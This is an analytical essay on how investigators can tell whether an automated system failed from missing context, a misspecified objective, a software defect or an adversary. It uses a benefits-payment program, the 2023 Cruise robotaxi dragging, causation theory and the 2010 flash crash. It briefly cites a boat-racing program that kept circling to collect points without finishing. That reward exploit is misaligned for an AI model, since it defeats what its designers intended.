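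Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield could accept all of this, since they already hold that misspecification is unavoidable. But reducing missing context to misspecification then explains very little. If every finite objective is misspecified, so is the objective of a program that has harmed nobody, and misspecification can't distinguish that program from the one that cut off the man in hospital. Similarly, a fire investigator can't explain a house fire just by reporting that oxygen was present, because oxygen is also present in houses that don't burn.

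A shorter objective might avoid the endless list. Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*, points out that lawmakers can't predict every circumstance either, and that legal standards help people apply shared expectations to situations nobody specified. One of his examples is fiduciary duty, the duty of someone such as a trustee to act in another person's interests. The office could similarly tell its program to stop a payment only when a conscientious official would. That instruction leaves its writer less to foresee, and in a sense it is complete, because it covers hospital stays and every other circumstance. But whether a conscientious official would stop this man's payment depends on whether he is ill, which the program would have to find out.

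### Trying and knowing

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano bases his definition of alignment on a similar division. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano (2018) calls a system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He compares it to a human assistant who is trying hard to help but may not know enough about the world to foresee a side effect, or may foresee it and not know that the operator would mind. Christiano classes both as failures of knowledge, and says that correcting them would make the assistant better without making it more aligned.

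This answers the reduction well for a human clerk. A clerk who wants to treat claimants fairly, but stops the man's money because nobody mentioned the hospital, has the right aim and lacks a fact, so changing the aim would not have helped.

However, this division differs from the one between context ignorance and objective misspecification. In another of Christiano's examples, a system buys apples because it believes the operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. Someone who looked only at the goal "buy apples" would call it the wrong objective. Christiano calls the system aligned because it was trying to do what the operator wanted. Its wrong goal came from a false belief about the operator's tastes. He accepts that a broader definition, under which this would be misalignment, is defensible.

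It is also unclear whether the payment program tries to do anything. Christiano admits that alignment becomes hard to talk about when a system's capabilities are very low, for instance when it can't recognise or communicate with its operator. Kenton and colleagues add that nobody knows how to define an AI system's intent mathematically. So for many narrow-model systems, only the people who wrote the rule were trying to do anything.

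### The reduction in reverse

The example of the apples suggests that the reduction could also run the other way, and that perhaps a wrong objective always results from somebody's ignorance. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold because he did not think about his food. OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game because its researchers did not foresee that the boat could keep collecting points by circling among the targets and never finish the race. If Alice had known about lava, she would have penalised it. A designer who knew everything relevant, including what everyone wanted, would apparently never write a bad objective by mistake.

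Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss an example that seems to support this. A robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room, and one day a vase stands in its path. Its reward doesn't cover vases, so it knocks the vase over. A human worker whose contract also pays per box and doesn't cover vases walks around it, because the worker knows that people object to breakages and that law and custom fill the gaps in a contract.

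The worker also needs to know about the particular room. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine that the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, so nobody would care about a broken vase. They then add that the vase is sacred, and that the patients believe breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. A rule against breaking things would not be enough, because what people want depends on facts like these.

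The reversed reduction is still too strong, because designers sometimes knowingly leave things out of an objective. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom, who studied jobs where an employer can measure only part of the work. A school may want high test scores but still pay its teachers a fixed salary, because paying for scores would lead them to neglect creative problem-solving, which is hard to measure. The school knows that its pay formula omits something it values. A benefits office may also know that its rule will cut off some ill people and decide that an exception costs too much to build.

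A designer may also know what they want but be unable to write it down. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up to the paper about Alice, assumes that the designer knows the true reward function "implicitly". Many people could recognise an unfair decision about a sick claimant without being able to write a rule that identifies every such decision. Not knowing how to write that rule is different from not knowing that claimants fall ill.

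A contractor might also understand exactly what the office wants but write a harsher rule to meet a savings target. The program then has an objective that the contractor knew its principals didn't want. So neither reduction holds in general. But both fit many cases, and there is a mathematical reason why the same behaviour so often fits either description.

### Trading beliefs against values

In standard decision theory, a system has a probability P(s) for each state s that the world might be in, and a value U(a,s) for taking action a in that state. It multiplies each value by the probability of its state, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total:

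Σ P(s)U(a,s)

Now take any other set of probabilities P′ that gives every state at least some chance. Change the values to make up for it:

U′(a,s) = U(a,s) × P(s)/P′(s)

When the second system multiplies U′ by P′, P′ cancels and leaves P(s)U(a,s). Every action therefore gets the same total in both systems, so they always make the same choice even though their beliefs and values differ.

In a simple invented example with two possible states, a claimant flew abroad months ago and the office has no record of her return. Either she has emigrated and the payment should stop, or she has returned and the border agency missed it. The program can stop the payment or continue it. Only the difference in value between the two actions matters, so continuing can be given a value of zero in both states, with stopping scored relative to it.

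Program A assigns a probability of 0.9 that she emigrated and 0.1 that she returned. It sets the value of stopping the payment at +1 if she emigrated and −5 if she returned. Its score for stopping is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, which is more than zero, so it stops the payment. Program B assigns each state a probability of 0.5, and sets the value of stopping at +1.8 if she emigrated and −1 if she returned. Its score is 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.4, so it also stops the payment.

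| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that she emigrated | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Probability that she returned | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Value of stopping if she emigrated | +1 | +1.8 |
| Value of stopping if she returned | −5 | −1 |
| Score for stopping | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Score after new evidence, unnormalised | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Suppose that half of the people with records like hers have in fact returned, and that the office shares Program A's values. With the right probabilities and values, stopping the payment would score 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, so the payment should continue. Program A stops it because its beliefs are wrong. Program B has accurate beliefs, but it also stops the payment because its objective is misspecified and puts too little weight on the harm of a wrongful stop.

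New evidence would not expose the difference, even though Program A has more to learn. Suppose the office finds that someone has used her library card, which is three times as likely if she has returned as if she hasn't. Each program multiplies its probability of "returned" by three and leaves its other probability unchanged. Program A's score for stopping becomes 0.9 × 1 + 0.3 × (−5) = −0.6. Program B's becomes 0.5 × 1.8 + 1.5 × (−1) = −0.6, so both now continue the payment.

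These scores are unnormalised because the new weights don't add up to 1. Dividing Program A's weights by 1.2 and Program B's by 2 turns them back into probabilities and gives scores of −0.5 and −0.3. Dividing by a positive number can't change which action a program prefers. The two programs will also prefer the same action after any other evidence, as long as they agree on how likely it would be in each state, because the evidence multiplies both sides of P′U′ = PU by the same amount. An investigator who watched them respond to such evidence would therefore never see them choose differently.

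### What behaviour can still reveal

Changing the beliefs can't hide every kind of wrong value. If both programs give a state nonzero probability, the factor P(s)/P′(s) is positive, so it can change the size of the value of stopping in that state but not its sign. Programs A and B both value continuing the payment above stopping it if the woman has returned, and they differ only in how much higher they value it.

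Suppose Program C is certain that she has returned and stops the payment anyway. Its probabilities can't explain the error, because it has no uncertainty. If it picks the action with the highest score, its objective is wrong. By the definition, then, a system that acts wrongly even when it is certain of the relevant facts has a misspecified objective. If a system acts rightly in every state when certain, any remaining errors are errors of degree, which we can attribute to either the probabilities or the size of the values.

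Suppose the program would have kept paying the man in hospital if it had been certain that he was ill. Then his case gives no sign that the objective treats known illness wrongly, but the objective may still be at fault. The program may have underestimated how many absent claimants are ill, or it may have had a fair estimate but put too little weight on what happens to them.

Investigators can settle this by measuring either the beliefs or the values directly. If a program stores probabilities, they can check a hundred cases it rated 0.9 and see whether about ninety of those people had emigrated. If only fifty had, the beliefs are wrong. Alternatively, the office can say how bad it considers a wrongful stop compared with the benefit of a correct one. If it says five times as bad, that fits Program A and rules out Program B.

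Many narrow-model systems store neither a probability nor a value. For example, a rule that stops payments after two missed Mondays doesn't include the probability of illness or a value for a wrongful stop, so investigators would need to look for evidence of both in minutes or emails from when the office chose the rule.

The problem is worse when a system's model leaves out a circumstance. In effect the probability of that circumstance is zero, so the formula gives it a value of zero whatever the system's other beliefs are. A program whose model omits hospital stays therefore behaves exactly like one that includes them but gives equal value to stopping and continuing the payment during a stay. Evidence can't help, because tripling a probability of zero still gives zero. Nor can anyone make the program certain that the man is in hospital without first adding hospital stays to its model, and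 whoever adds them must also decide how much they count, as Alice would have to do with lava.

### When the reasoning itself is in doubt

So far the system has always picked the action with the highest score. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption and ask whether an observer could infer what people want from their behaviour, given that people are often irrational. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes.

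Even if an observer knows what a person would do in every situation, any reward function fits that behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. A woman who always takes an umbrella when it rains may be rational and want to stay dry. She may instead want to get soaked but be so irrational that she always does the opposite of what would achieve it. Or she may want nothing and carry an umbrella anyway.

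When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help here, provided simplicity is measured in a reasonable programming language. Reversing both the wants and the planner in a sensible account of a person takes little more than two minus signs, so the result is about as simple as the original. They also argue, though they don't prove it, that a sensible account is more complicated than some of the absurd ones because it has to describe human biases in detail. An observer therefore needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and observation alone can't supply them.

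This problem is more general than the trade between beliefs and values. When only the beliefs can vary, behaviour still shows which action the system prefers in each state it considers possible. When the planner can vary too, even Program C might have the right values and choose the worst action available. A misplaced minus sign in the code could cause this, which would be a software defect. So before investigators blame the objective, they have to check that the program does what its specification says. They can usually do this for a payment program by reading the code.

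They can't read the office's code, though, and both reductions depend on what the office wanted. If it wrote a rule that cut off ill people, its conduct alone doesn't show whether it overlooked them or didn't mind. Most people would assume a benefits office doesn't want to leave patients without rent money. Armstrong and Mindermann think people often agree in such judgements because they share normative assumptions. But the two also cite evidence that these judgements vary between cultures, and that people describe their own values differently when the order of the questions changes. An investigator who concludes that the office forgot about hospitals is probably right, but is relying on an assumption about the office as well as on its records.

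## How could the cause of a single failure be tested?

An investigator who only watches a system act may never learn whether its information or its objective was wrong. After an accident, investigators can often run a repair test, in which they change the suspected cause, whether that is the code, the information, the objective or something an adversary did. For instance, they could run the test on the payment program as it was on the day it stopped the man's money.

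Failure rates can't replace these repair tests, each of which concerns a single case. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, illustrate the difference with two treatments for a disease that kills half of the people who go untreated. A mild treatment cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. A harsh treatment cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. With either treatment, 80 percent of patients survive. But nobody who dies after the mild treatment would have lived without it, while half of those who die after the harsh treatment would have. The *probability of necessity* is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without its suspected cause, given that both occurred. For death after treatment, it is 0 with the mild treatment and 0.5 with the harsh one.

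Working out this probability requires a model of how the treatment works as well as data, because no patient both takes a treatment and goes without it. Similarly, if wrongful stops fell by half after the benefits office connected its program to the hospital database, that wouldn't show whether the connection would have saved this man's payment. Unlike doctors, investigators can run a program twice on the same records, but they still have to estimate what people would have done, such as whether a clerk would have read a warning.

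### Checking the program against its specification

To test for a software defect, investigators need the specification in force that day, the version of the code that was running and a log of its inputs. They work out what the specification requires for those inputs and compare it with what the program did. If the two differ, they correct the code and run it again, because the bug may not have caused the harm. A program that prints the wrong date on its letters has a defect, but fixing the date wouldn't have kept the man's payment going. If the correction does prevent the harm, the result supports a software defect as the cause. If the program did what the specification required, investigators can rule out a defect for that run.

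This only works if people agree on what the specification requires, and even a speed limit can be interpreted in several ways. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits and reported the results in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), a paper for the Stanford conference covered in Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). According to Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, a sensor had recorded one car's speed over an hour-long commute, and the programmers worked without collaborating. Their programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit.

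Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) quotes the paper on one source of the disagreement. A car that stays above the limit produces many speeding readings in a row, and each programmer had to decide whether to count these as one offence or several. Several programmers who were told to follow the letter of the law found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would, since most officers allow a margin of 5 to 10 mph. Another group received a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed, and their programs still disagreed, though less.

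A driver who got sixty tickets for one minute of speeding would probably call the program faulty. The programmer could reply that every speed reading showed a violation. Until someone decides whether the law treats that minute as one violation or sixty, the code neither conforms nor fails to conform. That decision depends on what the lawmakers wanted, so investigators looking for a defect end up arguing about the objective.

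The programmers were computer science students at West Point, but there is little evidence that people with legal training would agree with each other more. *Cod(e)ifying The Law* describes an experiment in which legal experts and programmers turn a statute into software, and its preliminary results also show considerable variation. *ICAIL 2021*, a blog post about a conference on AI and law, summarises a study in which three people encoded the same legislation. The similarity of their rules rose from 16 percent in the first week to 38 percent in the second. The study had only three people and no authoritative account of what the legislature meant, so it can't show how much agreement is possible.

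### Supplying the missing fact

To test for context ignorance, investigators add the missing fact to the program's inputs and run the program again without changing its code or objective. Suppose the payment program has a field for authorised absences and keeps paying anyone with an entry there. If the investigators enter the man's hospital stay and the payment continues, the result supports context ignorance. They also need evidence that the fact was true at the time, that the program had not received it, and that the program could already respond to it.

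A positive result does not rule out the other causes. If a crashed import had kept the hospital record out of the system, entering the record by hand would also save the payment. The investigators therefore have to find out why the fact was missing.

A fixed rule is harder to test. A program that stops the payment after two missed Mondays never reads a note about the hospital, so adding one changes nothing. Adding any other fact outside the rule would also change nothing, so this result isn't evidence that the hospital stay was irrelevant. If the investigators add a field for absences, they must also write an instruction for using it, which changes the specification as well as the information. They could instead mark the man as present on both Mondays. The program would then keep paying, but only because someone had decided that being in hospital counts as signing in.

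So the information test gives no clear answer for the simplest systems, which are also the ones that most obviously seem to lack information. One way around this is to give a clerk the program's instructions and authority, and tell the clerk about the hospital. If the clerk keeps paying the benefits, a sensible reader of the rule would have made an exception, which is good evidence of what the office wanted. It is weaker evidence about why the program failed, because the clerk also knows what benefits are for.

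Investigators can add any fact to the input of a system that reads ordinary text, such as a language model, but adding a sentence about the hospital also suggests that somebody thinks the hospital is important. To check for this effect, they can instead add other true facts about the man, such as that he moved house in the spring, and see whether those also change the decision.

### Correcting the objective

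To test for objective misspecification, investigators keep the records as they were and give the program an objective that matches what its principals wanted. If the harm disappears, that supports misspecification. But they also have to check how the new objective affects other claimants, because it is easy to write an objective that prevents one particular harm, as "never stop a payment" would have prevented the man's loss.

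Suppose 100 claimants have missed two Mondays without giving a reason, and 90 of them have given up their claims while 10 are ill. Their records are identical, so if the program can only stop or continue payments, it has to treat them all the same way. If the office would rather pay 90 people by mistake than cut off 10 who are ill, its rule was wrong, and correcting it prevents the harm. If the office would still stop all 100 payments, the corrected objective is the same as the old one, and the man loses his money again. In that case, only better information could have distinguished him from the 90 who had given up their claims.

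Documents from before the harm, such as decisions on earlier appeals, are better evidence of what the office wanted than interviews after it, because few officials who have just heard about the man will say they meant to leave him without rent money.

### Removing the adversary

To test for adversarial exploitation, investigators undo what the suspected adversary did and leave everything else alone. If a former partner deleted the man's sick note, investigators restore it from a backup and run the program again. They also need access logs to show who changed the file, and evidence that the person did it on purpose, because the rerun would have the same result if a clerk had deleted the note by accident.

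Restoring the note also supplies a missing fact, so the adversary test and the information test will both succeed. It can also be hard to tell what would have happened without the adversary. For example, traders respond to one another's orders, so removing one trader's orders would change everyone else's. This is one reason researchers simulate flash crashes.

### The Cruise accident

A real accident shows how far these tests can go. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove forward about 20 feet, dragging her underneath. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause, and Cruise (2024) filed a redacted copy of Exponent's report with a California regulator.

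The dragging is the clearer case for the information test. The taxi's software chose how to respond to a collision partly by where the impact occurred. Just before contact, the laser sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the software wrongly concluded that she was at the side of the car. It was designed to pull over to the outermost lane after this kind of side impact and to make an emergency stop after a frontal one. If the same software had placed the impact at the front, the taxi would have stayed where it was. Exponent calls the error about location the root cause of the dragging.

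The software also lost track of the fact that the object was a person. This is the more obvious missing fact, but supplying it would not have kept the car still, because after a collision the software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle the same way as a pedestrian. Investigators therefore have to test each candidate fact separately.

A correct label for the edge of the lane on the taxi's map might also have prevented the dragging. When the taxi first stopped, it was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop. Because the map mislabelled the lane's edge, the software did not accept that position and moved the car again. Exponent lists this as a contributing factor.

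Changing the rule could also have worked, even with both of these errors. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) argues that the taxi should have waited for its remote operators before moving. The operators connected within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi had already set off about a twentieth of a second after stopping. Koopman suggests that Cruise's designers may have felt pressure to keep traffic moving, since stranded robotaxis had drawn much public criticism. If so, the rule reflected a choice about the objective, between blocking a road and moving a car that might have misjudged its situation.

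The initial collision gives a different result. The software had tracked both the Nissan and the pedestrian, and its predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either of them would get in the taxi's way, not whether they would hit each other. Supplying the relevant information would not have helped, because the software already had it and lacked a procedure for using it.

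Exponent also calculated that the taxi had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact to avoid the pedestrian completely. She had only just landed in its lane at that moment, so software that waited to detect her there would have had to brake immediately. But the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, which left about two seconds to react. Exponent nevertheless concludes that the taxi might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the first collision. That is hard to reconcile with its own calculation, and Koopman argues that the taxi could have stopped in time.

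Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or a software fault that could have contributed. The wrong map counts as a software fault if one treats the map as part of the software, but not if one treats it as information the software received. The adversary test is also misleading here. The law firm that investigated for Cruise wrote that the accident would never have happened without the hit-and-run driver, which seems true. But that does not make this a case of adversarial exploitation, because nothing suggests that the driver arranged the collision to exploit the taxi.

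Exponent relied on Cruise's documents, recorded data and staff, and said it did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. In describing its methods, Exponent does not mention rerunning the software with a corrected location, so the result of the information test is an inference from how the software was supposed to respond. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm that wrote the other report has both Cruise and General Motors as clients. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as they can.

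### When two repairs interact

Several repairs might each have prevented the dragging. In other failures, a single repair prevents only part of the harm, or none of it without another repair. The table gives two invented cases, each with 100 units of harm.

| Harm prevented | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the information alone | 60 | 0 |
| Fixing the objective alone | 60 | 0 |
| Fixing both | 100 | 100 |
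| Shapley value of each repair | 50 | 50 |

In Case A the repairs are partial substitutes. Each alone would have prevented 60 of the 100 units of harm. Since 60 and 60 add up to 120, there must be at least 20 units that either repair would have prevented. In Case B each repair is useless without the other. A benefits office would be in this position if its program had neither a link to the hospital database nor an exception for people in hospital. Adding only the link would supply records that no rule used, and adding only the exception would change nothing because the program would have no record of who was in hospital.

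The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of cooperation, is a common way to share out a joint effect. Each repair's share is the average amount it adds across all possible orders of the repairs. In Case A, fixing the information adds 60 units if it comes first and 40 if it comes after fixing the objective, for an average of 50. In Case B, it adds 0 if it comes first and 100 if it comes second, so the average is again 50. The share for fixing the objective is also 50 in both cases.

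Within each case the two repairs have identical figures, so Shapley's formula, like any method that treats them alike and divides up all 100 units, gives 50 to each. An office that could afford only one repair would want to know which case it was in, since one repair prevents 60 units of harm in Case A and none in Case B. Investigators can preserve this information by subtracting the two separate effects from the joint effect. The result is −20 in Case A, where the repairs overlap, and +100 in Case B, where they depend on each other.

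### Actual causes and blame

Case B is also a problem for the simplest definition of a cause, which is something without which the harm would not have occurred. Supplying only the missing information or correcting only the objective would have changed nothing, so by this definition neither fault was a cause. Yet fixing both would have prevented all of the harm.

*Causes and Explanations* (2005), by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, addresses cases like this by defining *actual causation*, the relation between a particular event and whatever caused it. Roughly, one event is an actual cause of another if both occurred and changing the first would have changed the second under some permitted *contingency*, meaning a way of fixing other parts of the story. The cause must also include nothing unnecessary. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it,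 but Billy's would have done so a moment later. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never touched the bottle, the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause.

For Case B, the contingency can be that somebody has already corrected the objective. Supplying the information would then prevent the harm, so the missing information counts as a cause, and by the same reasoning so does the faulty objective. In 2015 Halpern proposed a modified definition that only allows contingencies in which the other parts of the case stay as they actually were. Under this definition, the two faults together are the cause, and each is only part of it. Two investigators could therefore agree on every result of the repair tests and still disagree about whether missing context was "a cause".

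Hana Chockler and Halpern added a measure of degree in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). They define an event's responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that event. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. After a 6–5 win, each of the winner's six voters has a responsibility of 1. In Case B, each fault has a responsibility of 1/2. If either repair alone would have prevented all the harm, each fault would have a responsibility of 1. This measure therefore distinguishes two situations to which the Shapley value gives the same equal split.

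Chockler and Halpern define blame as the responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given their beliefs before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. One can also calculate blame from what a person should have known, as a court might when judging a doctor who prescribed a dangerous drug.

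This helps separate the information the program lacked from what its designer didn't know. The designer gets little blame for leaving out the database link if they had no reason to think that people in hospital would miss sign-ins, but much more if colleagues had already reported a dozen such cases. The program would have stopped the man's payment in both cases.

### Which cause people choose

When several faults are all causes, people tend to pick one as *the* cause, and their choice depends partly on what they think should have happened. Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser (2008) asked people about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take the pens and professors aren't, but both do. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left. People agreed much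 more strongly that the professor had caused the problem than that the assistant had.

The effect also appears when the thing that departs from the norm is a machine part. In *Cause and Norm* (2009), Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe describe a machine that short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. Only the black wire is supposed to touch it. When both do, people tend to name the red wire as the cause. Accident investigators could easily do the same, even if they accept the same repair tests. Someone who thinks hospitals ought to share their records will blame the missing link for the stopped payment, while someone who thinks a benefits rule ought to allow for illness will blame the rule.

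This tendency also seems to depend on how the causes combine. Thomas Icard, Jonathan Kominsky and Knobe (2017) found it when both events were needed for the outcome. When either event alone would have been enough, people tended to give less causal weight to the one that broke a norm. Case B has that second structure, since either fault alone would have produced all the harm. So people's intuitions about which fault "really" caused a harm may shift for reasons they don't notice. Investigators would do better to say which norm they are relying on and argue for it.

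### Why the missing fact looks obvious afterwards

Another problem with the information test is that someone must first decide which missing fact to supply. The payment program lacked thousands of facts, including the man's blood group and whether the buses were running, and his hospital stay stood out only because of the outcome.

Psychologists call the resulting error *hindsight bias*. In a 1975 study, Baruch Fischhoff described a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal to a group of people, and told some of them how it ended. Those who had been told an outcome rated it as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as though they didn't know it. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) found a similar effect in judgements of negligence. Some people decided whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood, and about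 three quarters thought the risk was too small to justify them. Others were told that the city had not taken the precautions and that a flood had occurred, and most of them found the city negligent.

Investigators can reduce the bias by using reviewers who don't know the outcome. They could mix the man's file with those of other absent claimants, list the facts the office could have obtained at the time, and ask the reviewers which they would check before stopping a payment. If most would check for a hospital stay, it was reasonable to expect the designers to think of it. If few would, its importance may have become clear only after the harm.

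Developers can also make the opposite mistake of describing an accident in so much detail that nobody could have foreseen it. Koopman reports that Cruise staff called the situation "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Pedestrians rarely tumble over a neighbouring car and land in front of a taxi, but Koopman points out that this one might also have seen the Nissan coming and run back across the taxi's path to the pavement. A designer would only have needed to foresee that somebody stuck in the next lane might come back across the taxi's lane.

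The best evidence against hindsight bias is a record made before the harm. In the taxi's data, almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the software's predicted paths for the two already indicated a possible collision.

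## What caused the failures in automated trading?

People still disagree about what caused the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the best-known failure in automated trading, partly because nobody can rerun a market the way engineers can rerun a car's software. That afternoon the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell nearly 1,000 points and soon regained most of the loss.

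In their official report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the staffs of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the start of the crash to one automated order to sell.

### E-minis, order books and execution algorithms

The order was for *E-mini S&P 500 futures*. A futures contract fixes a price now for a deal that the two sides will settle later. They settle an E-mini in cash rather than shares, according to the level of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One contract is worth $50 times the index, so each was worth about $55,000 that afternoon. A fund that owns shares can sell E-minis as a hedge, since the seller gains if the index falls.

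All E-mini trading takes place on one electronic exchange, which *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) describes. The exchange keeps an *order book*, a list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. A *limit order* sets the worst price a trader will take, and waits in the book if nobody will trade at that price. A *market order* trades immediately at the best price on offer. Everyone can see the quantities on offer at the ten best prices on each side, but not who is offering them.

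A market is *liquid* if people can trade large amounts without moving the price much. Even in a liquid market, a single order to sell tens of thousands of contracts would use up the best offers to buy and push the price down. The exchange also capped each E-mini order at 2,000 contracts, according to *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), an account of the day by CME Group, which owns the exchange. Large sellers therefore use an *execution algorithm*, a program that splits a big order into small ones and decides when to send each.

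### The staff account

The seller was a mutual fund company that the staff did not name. *Last week's flash crash catalyzed by one firm?* (Barr, 2010) reported that Reuters had identified it as Waddell & Reed within eight days. The company said it had traded futures as "part of the normal operation" of its funds (*Waddell & Reed*, InvestmentNews, 2010).

MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary of the staff's findings. At 2:32 p.m. the company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. It used an algorithm set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". Investors were already nervous about Greek debt, and the offers to buy in the E-mini order book had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

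The likely first buyers were *high-frequency traders*, firms whose programs trade rapidly and rarely hold much for long. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, while the price fell 3 percent. The firms then began to buy and resell the same contracts among themselves, which the staff called a "hot-potato" effect. In the 14 seconds starting at 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up owning only about 200 more. Offers to buy fell below 1 percent of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7 percent.

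At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. By then the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. It sold the rest by about 2:51, while prices were recovering.

Individual shares had a separate crisis. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to stop if prices moved too far. The systems stopped, and staff had to decide whether to restart them. Some wondered whether the prices were a data error, and some feared a catastrophe that they hadn't heard about yet. A significant number of firms withdrew from the market. Orders to sell at the best available price then met *stub quotes*, offers at absurd prices that market makers post only to satisfy a duty to quote a price, and some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than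 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels.

The firms whose programs stopped trading had planned for missing context. Their designers expected that a program would sometimes lack information about a situation, and made it stop and wait for a person. This was sensible for each firm, but so many stopped at once that almost nobody was left to buy. Whoever wrote the instruction "sell at the best available price" had assumed there would always be a serious offer to buy, which was no longer true.

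### Volume and liquidity

The company presumably wanted to sell its contracts without lowering their price much. In Zave and Jackson's terms, this was the requirement, and the specification was to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume. The domain assumption connecting the two is that heavy trading means many willing buyers. The staff concluded that volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity when prices are volatile.

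The assumption is especially risky for a seller whose own orders add to the volume. Suppose that B contracts would change hands each minute anyway, and that each contract the algorithm sells leads to m trades in all, counting the sale itself and any resales. Volume in minute t is then

V(t) = B + 0.09 × m × V(t−1)

If nobody resells, m is 1 and volume settles at about 1.1 times B. If m is 5, volume settles at about 1.8 times B, and the algorithm sells almost twice as fast as it would at ordinary volume. If m is more than about 11, volume grows every minute without limit, and the algorithm keeps selling faster. A real market is much more complicated, but this example shows how even 9 percent could lead to very fast selling if enough firms resell what they buy.

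Whether resales sped up the algorithm that day is less clear. High-frequency traders accounted for a little over 33 percent of trading from 2:41 to 2:44. Kirilenko and colleagues put their share at 34 percent over the previous three days, so their trading had grown only about as much as everyone else's. Their share jumped to 49 percent in the 14 seconds of hot-potato trading. But those seconds came immediately before the pause, and the algorithm set its pace by the previous minute's volume, so the jump could hardly have sped it up before the price reached its low. The algorithm probably sped up because volume rose, as the staff say, but most of that rise may have come from general alarm.

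### The earlier sale

The staff found that only two other one-day selling programs in the E-mini had been as large as this order in the previous twelve months, and the same company had run one of them. The company took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts in that earlier program, but about 20 minutes to sell that many on 6 May.

The two sales differed in more than whether they took account of price and time, so the comparison does not by itself show how much harm came from ignoring them. For the earlier sale, the company combined manual trading over the course of a day with several algorithms that took price, time and volume into account. The market was also different. The rows below give a rough idea of how much that mattered by showing how long a seller taking exactly 9 percent of volume would have needed at different times. The first row uses the average daily volume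 that Kirilenko and colleagues report, and the others use CME Group's figures for five-minute periods.

| Period | Contracts traded per minute | Time to sell 75,000 at 9 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Average, 3–5 May | 5,900 | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 6 May, 2:30–2:35 p.m. | 14,800 | 56 minutes |
| 6 May, 2:40–2:45 p.m. | 49,500 | 17 minutes |

So the same algorithm, still ignoring price, would have taken over two hours earlier that week. That is still less than half as long as the earlier sale took, so the company had chosen a faster method. On these figures, the faster method shortened the sale by more than two and a half hours, and the heavy trading on 6 May shortened it by about another two.

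### Did the algorithm behave well?

The market data firm Nanex rejected the official account. According to ai-CIO, a publication for investment managers, Waddell & Reed gave Nanex trading records, which Barclays certified. Nanex concluded that most of the company's selling came after the crash, and that its selling algorithm was "very well behaved" and stopped completely when prices fell sharply. Nanex blamed the firms that had bought the contracts and then resold 2,000 or more as fast as they could.

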